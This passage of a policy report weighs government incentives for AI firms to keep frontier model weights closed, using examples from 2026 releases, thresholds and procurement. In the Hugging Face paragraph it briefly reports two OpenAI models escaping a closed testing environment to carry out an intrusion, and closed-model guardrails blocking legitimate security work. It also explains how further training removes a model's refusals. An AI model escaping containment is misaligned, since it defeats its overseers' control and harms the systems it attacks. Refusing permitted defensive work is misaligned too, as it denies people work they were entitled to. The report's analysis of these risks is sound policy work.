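# Domestic incentives for AI firms to keep frontier model weights closed

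## Open and closed weights, and why a government might pay for closure

Domestic incentives for closed weights are benefits a government offers to AI companies in its own country in return for a promise not to publish the weights of their most capable models. The benefits could be government contracts, protection from lawsuits, cheap computing power, help with security or lighter regulation. A government worried about open release could also forbid it, or negotiate limits with other governments. Few published proposals discuss such incentives, so much of the case for and against them has to come from related programmes.

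A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers called parameters or weights. During training, the developer's computers repeatedly adjust these numbers until the model does its tasks well, and the finished file holds nearly everything the training produced. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A developer with closed weights keeps the file to itself and sells or grants access through a service it controls, such as a chat product or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability reached anywhere at the time.

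A model with open weights may still have private training data and code, and its licence may limit what users can lawfully do. There are several arrangements between a fully closed model and a fully open one.

| Form of access | Who holds the weights | What control the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Service only | The developer | It can change the model, filter requests and cut off a customer |
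| Service with customisation | The developer | The same, and it can check the data with which customers adapt the model |
| Weights under contract | Named customers or vetted researchers | It can end the contract or sue, but a recipient may leak the file |
| Partial or delayed release | Anyone, for a smaller or older model | It keeps full control of its strongest model only |
| Full open release | Anyone | It can publish a newer version, with no hold on existing copies |

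Staged release means moving down this table in steps and watching for trouble at each step. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, publishing larger and larger versions over nine months.

### What a developer gives up on release

Both sides in the American argument over open weights accept that nobody can recall weights once they are published. The technology companies that signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter in favour of release, concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the closed-model developer Anthropic, made the same point in a reply that the company published three days later.

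Releasing a model's weights also weakens its safeguards. The developer of a closed model usually trains it to refuse dangerous requests and runs filters on its own servers to catch what the model lets through. A downloaded copy comes without those filters. It still has the trained refusals, but a user who can modify the weights can remove them with further training of the same kind the developer used.

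Meta tried to strengthen the inner layer when it published the weights of its Muse Spark model in October 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the open version had additional safety training, showed strong safeguards in the risk categories measured and met the release thresholds in the company's own framework. These results come from Meta's tests of its own model, and good results on the model as released don't show how it behaves after someone deliberately retrains it. Amodei describes recent work by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training as a promising way to make open models safer.

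A developer that releases its model's weights also loses the ability to monitor what happens on other people's machines. The operator of a closed service can see requests, notice a customer working towards a cyberattack, and close the account. It can also repair a flaw for every user at once, whereas repairs to an open model reach only those who choose to install them.

Hardware is still a barrier to running open models, but a shrinking one. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time, and Meta reports that it runs on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Those computers are expensive, but no data centre is needed. Running such a model for many users is harder. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* notes that open models can need considerable computing resources and expertise at scale.

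### What the public gains from release

Users of open models want the developer to lose this control. A hospital can run the model on its own machines and keep patient records in the building. A company that has built its products around a downloaded model doesn't have to worry that the supplier will withdraw it or raise the price. Researchers can inspect the model, alter it and watch what changes, which a closed service mostly prevents. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access even to the Chinese open models would be a big problem for research (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*).

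Once a model's weights are public, any company with servers can offer it. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes how competition among these companies pushes the price down towards the cost of computing. Seven outside API platforms sold access to Muse Spark Open on the day of its release.

Open weights can sometimes help security too. Subimal Bhattacharjee, a policy adviser writing in NDTV's *The Great AI Rift*, says that when Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, was breached in 2026, it reportedly had to defend itself with a Chinese open model because the guardrails on closed models blocked the security work. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the intruders were two OpenAI models that had escaped a closed testing environment. Bhattacharjee also cautions against overstating the demand for openness, because large companies' use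 of open models has reportedly fallen as they will pay more for support and the best performance.

### Which firms might release, and why they differ

Whether a firm publishes depends largely on what it sells. Nvidia makes most of the processors on which AI models run, so a free model is good for its main business. Meta earns its money from advertising, and NDTV's contributor says that giving weights away costs it little and undercuts rivals who charge for access. For OpenAI and Anthropic, which do charge for access, publishing the weights of a leading model would mean giving away the product. They also worry about distillation, in which one model is trained on the outputs of another and acquires much of the original's skill at a fraction of the cost. The Manhattan Institute cites this fear as one reason the leading laboratories do not open even their older models.

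Firms may also release model weights partly on principle. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued that a handful of companies should not control advanced AI. But Meta has released both open and closed models. It built its reputation among developers on the open Llama models, then introduced Muse Spark as a closed flagship in April 2026. In August it published a small open model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to release Spark's weights as well.

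Meta kept that promise on 15 October. It released the weights of version 1.2 under a licence with some commercial limits, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) reports that Meta's stronger Muse Wonder models are available only through the company's own services. Meta, the best-known American champion of openness, therefore releases the weights of only some of its models and keeps its best ones closed without being paid to.

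Reflection AI, an American start-up, followed a day later with the release of Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters (Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes*). The company had planned to use Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows commercial use. Nvidia publishes its own smaller Nemotron models, and in March 2026 it assembled a coalition of eight laboratories, including the French developer Mistral, to build frontier-grade open models. Meta and Reflection are thus the two firms outside China with large new releases in the autumn of 2026, and the Nvidia coalition is the most likely source of another.

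None of these releases leads the field. On Terminal Bench, a test of command-line work, Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026) gives Beam 80.1, against 88.3 for Kimi K3 and 90.6 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, both Chinese open-weight models. On DeepSWE, a harder programming test, Beam trailed the DeepSeek model by almost 30 points. According to figures from Meta's table, relayed by Arab48, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on one coding test where Kimi K3 scored 85, but came out ahead on a test of choosing and using tools. Meta describes Muse Spark Open as the "most capable US open-weight model", a comparison that excludes the Chinese models.

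### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually express this distance as the number of months between the best closed model reaching a given level and an open model matching it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the lag at about four months in May 2026, for general capability measured across many benchmarks. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put it at four to seven months for cyber tasks alone. The institute's range is more relevant to a government whose main fear is hacking, while Epoch's figure is more informative about the market. Neither estimate measures the lag in biology, where the worst fears lie.

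Amodei gives a similar estimate, though for Chinese developers in general. He says distillation can bring them within "a few months" of the American frontier. Bhattacharjee adds that open models cost roughly a third as much per unit of capability.

Because of this lag, only companies that can monitor its use have a dangerous capability for some months after it first appears, and they and the government can use that time to prepare defences. After that, anyone can download a model with a comparable capability, unless the leading open-weight developers stop publishing their weights. Most of those developers are Chinese, and whether they continue may depend partly on export controls that Beijing is drafting.

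### The dispute of July 2026

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, nearly matched the performance of American frontier models at a fraction of the cost, and its release started a dispute in Washington. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was weighing action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distilling American ones. On 24 July, about 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published an open letter to try to prevent such action. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reported 235 signatories by 2 August, and Anthropic was not among them.

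The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and ordinary businesses use advanced AI without paying frontier prices for every task, and keep a few suppliers from capturing the economic gains. On security, they argue that attackers will have advanced AI in any event, so defenders need models of comparable strength, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure whose flaws outsiders cannot see. They ask Washington to avoid premature restrictions and to expand access to computing power for start-ups and researchers. Public computing power is also one of the things a government might offer firms in return for keeping their weights closed.

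Amodei's reply, dated 27 July, opposed the letter less than its reception suggests. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and agreed that they widen access and strengthen competition. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop the criminals and terrorists he worries about, who are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American companies. He proposed tighter controls on chips going to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and compulsory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

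Amodei disagrees with the signatories that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the reverse is at least as likely, and gives biology as an example. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while a vaccine campaign takes years even when it goes well. The letter's software analogy is weakest here, since a patch can reach millions of machines overnight and nothing comparable exists for human immunity. The signatories have a stronger case on cyberattacks, or at least one that testing could confirm. Amodei wants tests before release to settle the question case by case, and he accepts that they would have to be global and include China.

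Both sides have a commercial interest. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Amodei conceded that a ban would shield American laboratories from competition but denied that this was his aim. Nvidia has an equally clear interest in free models. These motives are a reason to check each claim against evidence, but they don't show which claims are false.

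### Federal policy towards open weights

American policy has favoured openness under two administrations. In July 2024 the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, concluded under an executive order from President Biden that there was no need at that time to restrict the release of model weights, as Fortune (2024) reported. It recommended that the government keep watching for risks that might justify restrictions later. The NTIA was assessing the models of 2024, which were far weaker than today's. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 left the choice between open and closed release to developers and promised a supportive environment for open models. In August 2026 the administration's voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release did not cover open ones, although The Daily Signal reported that it might later.

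A bill in Congress, Representative Gabe Evans's Open-Source AI Leadership Act, would also support American open models. The Commerce Department would identify what keeps businesses from adopting them and develop policies to help. It would assess the risks of models from foreign adversaries, including data security and help with biological weapons, and publish comparisons with American alternatives. A House subcommittee approved the bill on 1 September 2026 and sent it to the full committee, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026). It appears to be H.R. 10152, introduced on 27 August, which PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th) Congressional Activities* lists with the same stated purpose. If it does not become law before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

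### The case for paying

Policy leans toward open weights, so a government that offered money or favours for closure would be changing direction. The economic argument for doing so starts from the premise that a firm decides whether to publish weights based on its own gains and losses, while most of the harm from misuse would fall on other people.

The release gap, *g*, is defined here as a firm's expected gain from publishing a model's weights minus its expected gain from keeping them closed. A benefit worth *b* to the firm changes its decision only if *g* is positive and *b* is larger than *g*. If a hypothetical chip maker expects to earn $2 billion from publishing a model, through extra hardware sales, and $1.5 billion from selling access to it, its release gap is $500 million, and a smaller benefit would not persuade it to keep the weights closed. For a company in Anthropic's position,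 *g* is almost certainly negative, so a payment would reward it for what it already does. Such a payment would lack what economists call additionality, the extent to which a benefit changes what its recipient does.

The bargain is worthwhile for the government only if the expected harm that closure prevents exceeds the cost of the benefit plus the public's loss of cheaper AI, independent research and competition. The cost of the benefit need not equal *b*, its value to the company. A legal protection may be worth a great deal to a company and cost the treasury little in cash, though it may shift costs onto others, such as people who can no longer sue.

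Releasing model weights can't be undone, which strengthens the case for paying developers to keep them closed, at least for a while. A developer that waits a year can still publish the model, with another year of evidence about what it can do. Advocates of open weights reply that a year is a long time in this field, and that users who want open weights will spend it building on Chinese models.

No government appears to have offered a firm an explicit benefit for keeping its weights closed. The leading American laboratories have asked Congress for a safe harbor from antitrust law, which would shield them from liability when they cooperate against security threats and the theft of their models. The nearest published proposal, from the Manhattan Institute, would grant the safe harbor on condition that the laboratories publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule,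 once those versions pass independent risk evaluations. Since the laboratories want this protection enough to lobby for it, a government that preferred closure could instead offer it in exchange for a promise to keep weights closed.

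## Deciding what promise to buy and from which firms

Before a government can price a firm's promise not to publish weights (a "closure promise"), it has to decide which models the promise covers, how long it lasts and what the firm may still do with the weights. It also has to decide which firms to approach, because most American companies that can build a frontier model have no plans to publish its weights.

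### Which models the promise covers

The simplest test uses training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists two such thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶.

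A firm plans its compute budget before training starts, so it knows early whether a promise with a compute threshold will apply. But compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends against basing high-stakes decisions directly on it. For example, a closure promise with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would not have applied to an American equivalent of Kimi K3, the Chinese model that set off the dispute of July 2026. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) estimates that no Chinese model released by late October had crossed that threshold, and that the largest had used about a fifth as many operations.

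A firm that wanted to publish could also design a model to fall just below the line. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe four ways to do it:

- The firm can fine-tune a model that sits below the threshold, meaning that it trains the model further on specialised data, if the rules don't count this extra work.
- It can train a new model with the help of an existing one, which can cut the compute needed by up to about ten times.
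- It can enlarge a smaller trained model instead of starting from scratch, which saves 20 to 76%.
- It can rely on inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering. Raising this a hundredfold to a thousandfold usually makes up for a hundredfold cut in training compute.

Inference compute is a particular problem with open weights because whoever downloads a model decides how long it runs on each question. A group with enough processors could use a model below the threshold to match the results of a covered model.

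Pistillo and Villalobos suggest counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, and adjusting for the compute saved by other techniques. The government would then need to know how the firm built the model, and the firm would have a reason to keep its fine-tuning compute just below 15%.

Any fixed compute threshold also goes out of date. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of capability, which is a reason to lower the threshold over time. But *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says the 10²⁶ standard is meant to rise, so that it affects only a few systems. A government that fears a specific capability, such as help with making a virus more dangerous, should lower the threshold as that capability requires less compute, while one that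 wants to cover only the handful of models at the frontier should raise it.

A parameter threshold is easy to check, since anyone with the file can count the parameters, but it is also easy to avoid. China's draft export controls include a threshold of two trillion parameters, and ChinaTalk points out that a laboratory could build a slightly smaller model. Meta's Muse Spark Open and Reflection's Beam would fall far below that threshold. The agreement would also have to specify whether the threshold applies to all of a model's parameters or only those active at one time.

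A government could instead define coverage by how a model compares with its rivals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses a similar definition: a model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. These definitions are based directly on performance and don't need a new numerical threshold each year. However, the number of models they cover depends on the pace of progress, and a model can stop qualifying because competitors improved, even though it is no less dangerous than before.

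Different tests can also rank the same model differently. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that K3 scored close to leading Western models on popular benchmarks but far behind on a British government test of cyber capabilities. Conversely, a specialised biology model could score badly on general tests and still have a dangerous skill. If the agreement relied on public leaderboards, a firm could stay off them by not submitting its model until it had published the weights.

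Measuring dangerous capabilities comes closest to what the government cares about. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have internal frameworks in which such capabilities trigger stronger controls, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 also takes this approach. It directs agencies to develop a classified test of cyber capability and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). The order's voluntary review leaves out open-weight models, so a government would have to extend the test to those models to use it for closure promises. It would also need a separate test for biology.

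Firms can get a low score on a capability test by giving the model few tools or little time, or by leaving its trained refusals in place. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that the worst behaviour found in testing is only a lower bound on what a model could do, and that outside assessors rarely get more than a few weeks. Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's AI company, says in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that it dealt with refusals by training versions of its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then measuring what they could do. These versions gave no new help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons beyond what existing open models offered. The company ran this study itself, although four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release.

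Keeping the test secret makes it harder for a firm to train a model to fail it. But a firm that can't see the test can't predict whether its next model will cross the threshold, and it will ask for more money to accept that risk. A practical agreement would use compute to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide which ones the promise covers.

### How long the promise lasts

A permanent promise gives the most protection in principle, but most of that protection soon has no value. If open models stay about four months behind closed ones, as Epoch AI estimated, a firm that promised permanent closure would within a year be withholding a model no stronger than ones anyone could download. The firm would still want compensation for the later years, and the public would go without a free model for no gain in safety.

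A fixed term is easier to price, but its length is hard to choose in advance. If the term is one year and a comparable open model appears after four months, the government pays for eight months of closure that protects nobody. If no such model appears, the firm can publish a dangerous model the day the term ends.

The promise could end instead when a comparable open model exists. Thinking Machines applied a similar standard to its Inkling models, asking whether their release would add material risk beyond that of open models already available. It considered this test necessary but not sufficient, and also looked at whether the models' handling of images and audio, or the ease of customising them, would make harmful capabilities easier to use. Ending the promise this way stops the government from paying for closure once it is pointless, but lets other developers, including foreign ones, determine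 the end date. It could also let risk build up over successive releases, because each of ten models could look harmless next to a slightly weaker predecessor while the tenth was far more dangerous than the first.

The promise could also end when the model passes a safety evaluation. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels research centre, proposes this as the general rule for advanced open models, with access widening in proportion to demonstrated safety. Some firms already do this voluntarily. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that Thinking Machines published Inkling's weights in July and held back those of Inkling-Small until it had finished testing. OpenAI delayed an open-weight model in 2025, citing safety.

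There is no agreed standard yet for passing the evaluation. Thinking Machines says its approach is not a complete release standard, and leaves open what evidence should justify moving from one stage of access to the next. A payment that stopped when the model passed would also give the firm a reason to delay the evaluation, so the total payment shouldn't grow with the time the evaluation takes.

A promise with a fixed term and an early exit avoids the worst of these problems. The firm could exit early if an open model performed comparably to its own on tests named in the agreement. The government could add the right to extend the term if the firm's model still fails a safety evaluation near the end, but the firm would charge for that.

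### What the firm may still do with the weights

If the promise barred only the public download of the finished model, a firm could still publish nearly the same thing. It could publish a late checkpoint, a copy saved near the end of training, which may be almost as capable as the final version. It could also publish a lightly fine-tuned version under a new name.

A closure promise could borrow wording from California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Pistillo and Villalobos report that the bill's term "covered model derivative" included unmodified copies of a covered model, copies with limited fine-tuning and copies combined with other software. A distilled model probably falls outside that wording because it is not a copy, so the promise would need a separate clause for it. That clause could apply only to distilled models that reach the capability threshold themselves,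 because a ban on publishing any distilled model would also block small, cheap models that are safe to release.

Licences to hosting companies need limits too. A cloud provider that runs a model on its own account needs a copy of the weights. If the developer gave copies to dozens of providers and let them pass the file on, the weights would be public in practice. The agreement could limit hosting to named companies that meet security rules and may not redistribute the file. Licence terms alone offer little protection once the weights are widely released. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's open models although the licence prohibited it.

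Some kinds of access can continue without much risk and reduce what the public loses. Özcan and colleagues suggest that credentialed researchers could download models too risky for general release, under an arrangement like UK Biobank's, which gives vetted scientists access to medical data. Other researchers could work in a sandbox, an isolated environment for experimenting with the model without holding the weights.

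Thinking Machines describes more of the steps between a closed service and open weights. A developer can first give access to a small group of defenders, who use the model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have it, and then offer monitored access to everyone. It can also let customers fine-tune the model on its servers, where it can watch for misuse and withdraw access. The company says this captures most of the benefits of openness, but it sells such a service, called Tinker, and its claim overstates the benefits for users who need the model on their own machines.

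Safety researchers need deeper access than ordinary customers. They could examine and alter open weights directly, which let them discover how easily a user can remove a model's refusals. A promise that denied them this access would make it harder to find out when a model is safe enough to publish.

The promise should also let the firm deliver weights to government enclaves, which are secure computing facilities where agencies can test a model or use it on classified material. Each additional copy increases the risk of theft, so the agreement should name the recipients and specify the security they must maintain.

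Finally, the promise could leave the firm free to publish smaller models. This makes the promise cheaper, but also closer to what many firms already do. In 2025, for example, Alibaba published a wide range of its Qwen3 models but kept the largest closed (Understanding AI, *The best Chinese open-weight models*, 2025).

### Which firms would change their decision

A firm accepts the offer if the benefit, *b*, is at least as large as the release gap, *R* − *C*, where *R* is the firm's value from releasing the weights and *C* is its value from keeping them closed.

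Suppose Firm M values releasing a model at $900 million, because a free model would increase sales of its other products, and values keeping it closed at $500 million. Its release gap is $400 million. M would refuse an offer of $300 million to keep the model closed but accept one of $500 million, which would leave it $100 million better off than releasing the model.

Suppose four other firms sell access to closed models and have a negative release gap. They would accept almost any offer that covers their paperwork costs. If the government started with a low offer and raised it gradually, these four would sign first, without changing their behavior, and M would sign last. At $500 million each, the government would pay the five firms a total of $2.5 billion and change only M's decision.

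Such an offer has very poor additionality, which is a practical problem for the United States. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup based on the vendors' own pages, lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all with closed weights. Paying these companies to promise to keep their flagships' weights closed would probably waste money.

Economists have measured additionality in programmes that pay landowners not to cut down trees. Juan Robalino and Alexander Pfaff (2013), in *Ecopayments and Deforestation in Costa Rica*, studied the first years of a national scheme and estimated that each year it prevented clearing on at most two of every thousand enrolled hectares. The effect was small mainly because few people were clearing forest in the first place.

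A scheme in Uganda did better. *Cash for carbon* (Seema Jayachandran and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomised trial in 121 villages, 60 of which were offered payments. Over two years, tree cover fell by 4.2% in those villages and by 9.1% in the others, so the payments roughly halved the loss. But about 91% of the tree cover survived even without payments, so much of the money probably went to owners who would have kept their trees anyway.

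As with forest payments, paying for closure promises achieves most when the firm might really release its weights otherwise. Saving half the trees in a forest is still worth something, but one published model can make several other firms' closure pointless if it has the same capabilities. However, a government can study each of a handful of AI firms closely, which it can't do with thousands of landowners.

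The American firms most likely to publish are Meta, Nvidia, Reflection and Thinking Machines. Thinking Machines says it has not yet published a frontier model, and neither have the other three. A promise that covers only frontier models would therefore apply mainly to firms that wouldn't publish them anyway. If the government widened the definition to cover the models these four firms do publish, it would be paying to withhold capabilities that people can already get by downloading Chinese models. The most useful promise would cover future models from firms that intend to publish and may reach the frontier. Thinking Machines, for example, was already training more powerful successors to Inkling in July, according to Axios. The government would have to make its offer before anyone knew how capable those models would be.

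### How to make the offer

The government could offer every firm the same benefit, offer a menu of agreements, or limit the offer to firms with a record of releasing models. The table applies each option to Firm M and the four closed sellers. All figures are assumed, and the benefit is treated as cash.

| Offer | Who signs | Cost | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, $300 million | The four closed sellers | $1.2 billion | 0 |
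| Uniform, $500 million | All five firms | $2.5 billion | 1 |
| Menu of $20 million or $500 million with a price cap | All five, with M choosing the larger benefit | $580 million | 1 |
| $500 million for firms with a release record | M | $500 million | 1 |

A uniform offer is simple and hard to attack as favouritism. However, the government doesn't know M's release gap, and M has an incentive to exaggerate it. If the government guesses too low, it pays only the firms that would have kept their weights closed anyway. Competitive bidding would make this worse, since the firms with the least to give up could make the lowest bids.

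Offering firms a menu of agreements is meant to reveal what they want through what they choose. In the example, any firm can have $20 million for a simple promise, or $500 million if it also caps the price of access to its model. Suppose the cap would cost each closed seller $600 million in lost sales, but would cost M, which earns its money elsewhere, only $50 million. The closed sellers would lose $100 million on the larger agreement, so they would choose the smaller one. M would choose the larger one, because it would have $450 million left after the cost of the cap, which is more than its release gap. The cap would also give the public back some of the cheap access it lost through closure.

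The $20 million payments go to firms that already keep their frontier weights closed, so they only insure against a firm later deciding to release them. OpenAI, which mostly sells closed access, published open-weight models in August 2025. A government that saw little risk of such firms releasing frontier weights could drop these payments and save $80 million.

The menu fails if the government misjudges the firms' costs. If the cap cost the closed sellers only $450 million, they would gain $50 million from the larger agreement, and all five firms would take it. If the cap cost M more than $100 million, M would refuse and publish its weights. These margins are narrow, and the firms know their own costs much better than the government does.

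An offer limited to firms with a record of open releases requires less information, but its success depends on what counts as a record. Understanding AI lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Nvidia among the American companies that released open models in 2025, so a loose definition would let in firms whose flagship models are closed. If one of the four closed sellers in the example had once published a small model, the cost would double to $1 billion. A stricter rule could require firms to have published their strongest model, but that would exclude Meta, which keeps its Muse Wonder models closed.

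This approach also gives firms a reason to publish something just to qualify. The government can prevent that by counting only releases from before it announced the offer, but then it misses newcomers such as Thinking Machines, which released its first model in July 2026 and would have had no record a month earlier. Firms that had kept their weights closed for safety reasons would also complain, fairly, that the government was rewarding their less cautious competitors.

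Because so few firms are involved, the government could look at each firm's release record along with evidence about the particular model, such as signed agreements with hosting companies or a budget for preparing the public version. Such evidence is harder to fake than a press release, but a firm expecting $500 million could afford to produce some of it.

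## Government purchasing as the reward

Federal agencies already buy AI models, so the government could ask its suppliers to promise to keep their frontier model weights closed, and it would not have to create a new subsidy. It would also get a service for its money. If an agency needed that service anyway, the only drawbacks of the promise would be that the agency has fewer firms to choose from or pays more than it would in an open competition.

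### How a purchasing preference works

The strictest version makes the promise to keep weights closed a condition of eligibility, so an agency considers bids only from firms that have signed. Signing gives a firm the right to compete, which can be worth little because the firm earns nothing until it wins a contract. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, joined the schedule of the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs common contracts for the whole government. Fortune (2025) reported that every federal office could then buy xAI's products, but a listing doesn't oblige any office to do so.

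An agency could instead let every firm bid and give signatories extra points in the evaluation. The points affect the outcome only when bids are otherwise close, and a signatory gains nothing until the agency picks a winner.

A reserved contract vehicle is a framework agreement under which agencies place orders later, and only with firms that have promised to keep their frontier model weights closed. Those firms face fewer competitors for as long as the agreement lasts, which may be several years. However, agencies may place few orders under it.

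With an advance commitment, the agency promises, before the firm decides whether to publish the weights, that it will buy a stated amount. The firm can then make its decision knowing what it will earn, which none of the other arrangements allows. In exchange, the government takes the risk that the model disappoints or that a better one appears before delivery.

If Firm M, the hypothetical developer with a release gap of $400 million, earns a 25% margin, a $200 million contract gives it $50 million in profit. Eight such contracts, worth $1.6 billion in total, would close the gap if M would have won none of them without the promise. If M might have won some anyway, only the improvement in its chances counts. The table assumes that M normally has a 30% chance of winning a $200 million contract.

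| Preference | M's chance without the promise | M's chance with it | Added expected profit per contract | Contracts needed to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition of eligibility | 0% | 30% | $15 million | 27, worth $5.4 billion |
| Extra points | 30% | 40% | $5 million | 80, worth $16 billion |
| Reserved vehicle | 30% | 50% | $10 million | 40, worth $8 billion |
| Advance commitment | 30% | 100% | $35 million | 12, worth $2.4 billion |

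In every row except the last, the total is the value of the contracts M competes for, not the amount it receives. The probabilities are invented, but the total will exceed $1.6 billion if M isn't certain to win with the promise or has any chance of winning without it.

Timing reduces the value further, because M gives up the most in the first months after training, when its model is still ahead of the free alternatives, while federal orders arrive over years. The orders can also stop, since the AI contract clause that GSA issued in September 2026 lets the government suspend use of a model at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. A cautious firm would ask for a minimum payment, or for the right to publish the weights if the orders don't come.

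### What federal contracts are worth

The Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office made the best-known federal awards to frontier laboratories. It awarded OpenAI $200 million in June 2025 and split another $600 million evenly among Anthropic, Google and xAI in July (Breaking Defense, 2025). Intelligence Community News' *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies* describes the $200 million as a ceiling for each firm, and Bowden (2025), in *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts*, reports that the contracts last two years. The department would therefore spend the full $800 million only if it used every option in all four contracts.

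If Firm M had won all four awards and the department had spent every dollar, M would have made $200 million in profit at a 25% margin, half its release gap. A single award brings in at most $100 million a year on average, which is 1% of revenue for a company with annual sales of $10 billion and 0.2% for one with $50 billion.

The awards also look small beside what the leading laboratories raise from investors. Anthropic raised $30 billion in one funding round in February 2026 (Grogan, 2026, *The End of the Foundation Model Era*), 150 times the ceiling of its Pentagon award.

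A federal contract can be worth more than its profit, because it gives a supplier experience with classified work and may reassure banks and hospitals considering the same model. But a contract helps a newcomer much more than it helps an established laboratory. For a start-up such as Reflection or Thinking Machines, $100 million a year from one customer could pay for a good part of its research. Both are also among the few American firms whose decision about releasing weights a government might want to change. So is Nvidia, but a contract of this size would make little difference to a company that earns its money from chips.

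Government purchasing is most promising as a reward for small firms that plan to publish their weights and may soon reach the frontier. An advance purchase commitment suits these firms best because they need money before they have a model to sell. It is also the riskiest arrangement for the government, since the firm may never produce a frontier model.

### What agencies want as buyers

An agency that buys AI has good reasons to prefer open weights. It wants to be able to change suppliers, run the model on networks not connected to the internet, and keep using it if the supplier decides to stop providing it. A purchasing preference for closed weights would make all three harder.

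In memorandum M-25-22, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs agency purchasing, issued guidance against depending on one vendor. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) links this policy to the portability terms in GSA's clause. Under these terms, suppliers must let agencies export their data in open or standard formats and may not impose restrictions that materially hinder a move to another service.

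These terms make it easier to move the data, but not the model. An agency that leaves a closed supplier can take its documents, but it has to adapt and test another model for the same work. With an open-weight model, it could change the hosting company and keep the model. It could also keep using an old version that works well, whereas the developer of a closed service can retire a version when it likes. GSA's clause requires the contractor to pass on the developer's notice of a retirement within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the successor.

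CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* compares model weights to the technical data a mechanic needs to maintain an aircraft. When the Army chose a new assault aircraft in a programme worth nearly $70 billion, it rejected a bid that was $3.6 billion lower because the bidder did not fully meet its requirements for open systems. The winning firm gave full access to the maintenance data. CSIS argues that several companies could similarly compete to retune and maintain an open model for the military, while a closed developer is unlikely to let rivals modify its weights.

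CSIS calls its evidence preliminary and does not estimate the savings. It also notes that having open models available strengthens the government's position when it negotiates with closed suppliers. If promises to keep weights closed removed the best American open models from the market, agencies could pay more for closed ones.

Existing purchasing rules favour some kinds of openness. OMB's December 2025 guidance against ideological bias in AI exempts models acquired under free, open-source licences, as Crowell & Moring's *In Bid To Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) explains. Under the final GSA clause, contractors don't have to apply the foreign-control requirements to a "fully open model", one whose developer has published the architecture, code and data as well as the weights. FedScoop notes that open-weight models, whose developers publish only the weights,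 do not get this exception. A preference for closed weights would reverse this approach, and GSA would have to decide how to treat fully open models, which are no safer to release than open-weight ones.

### Use rights that a supplier cannot withdraw

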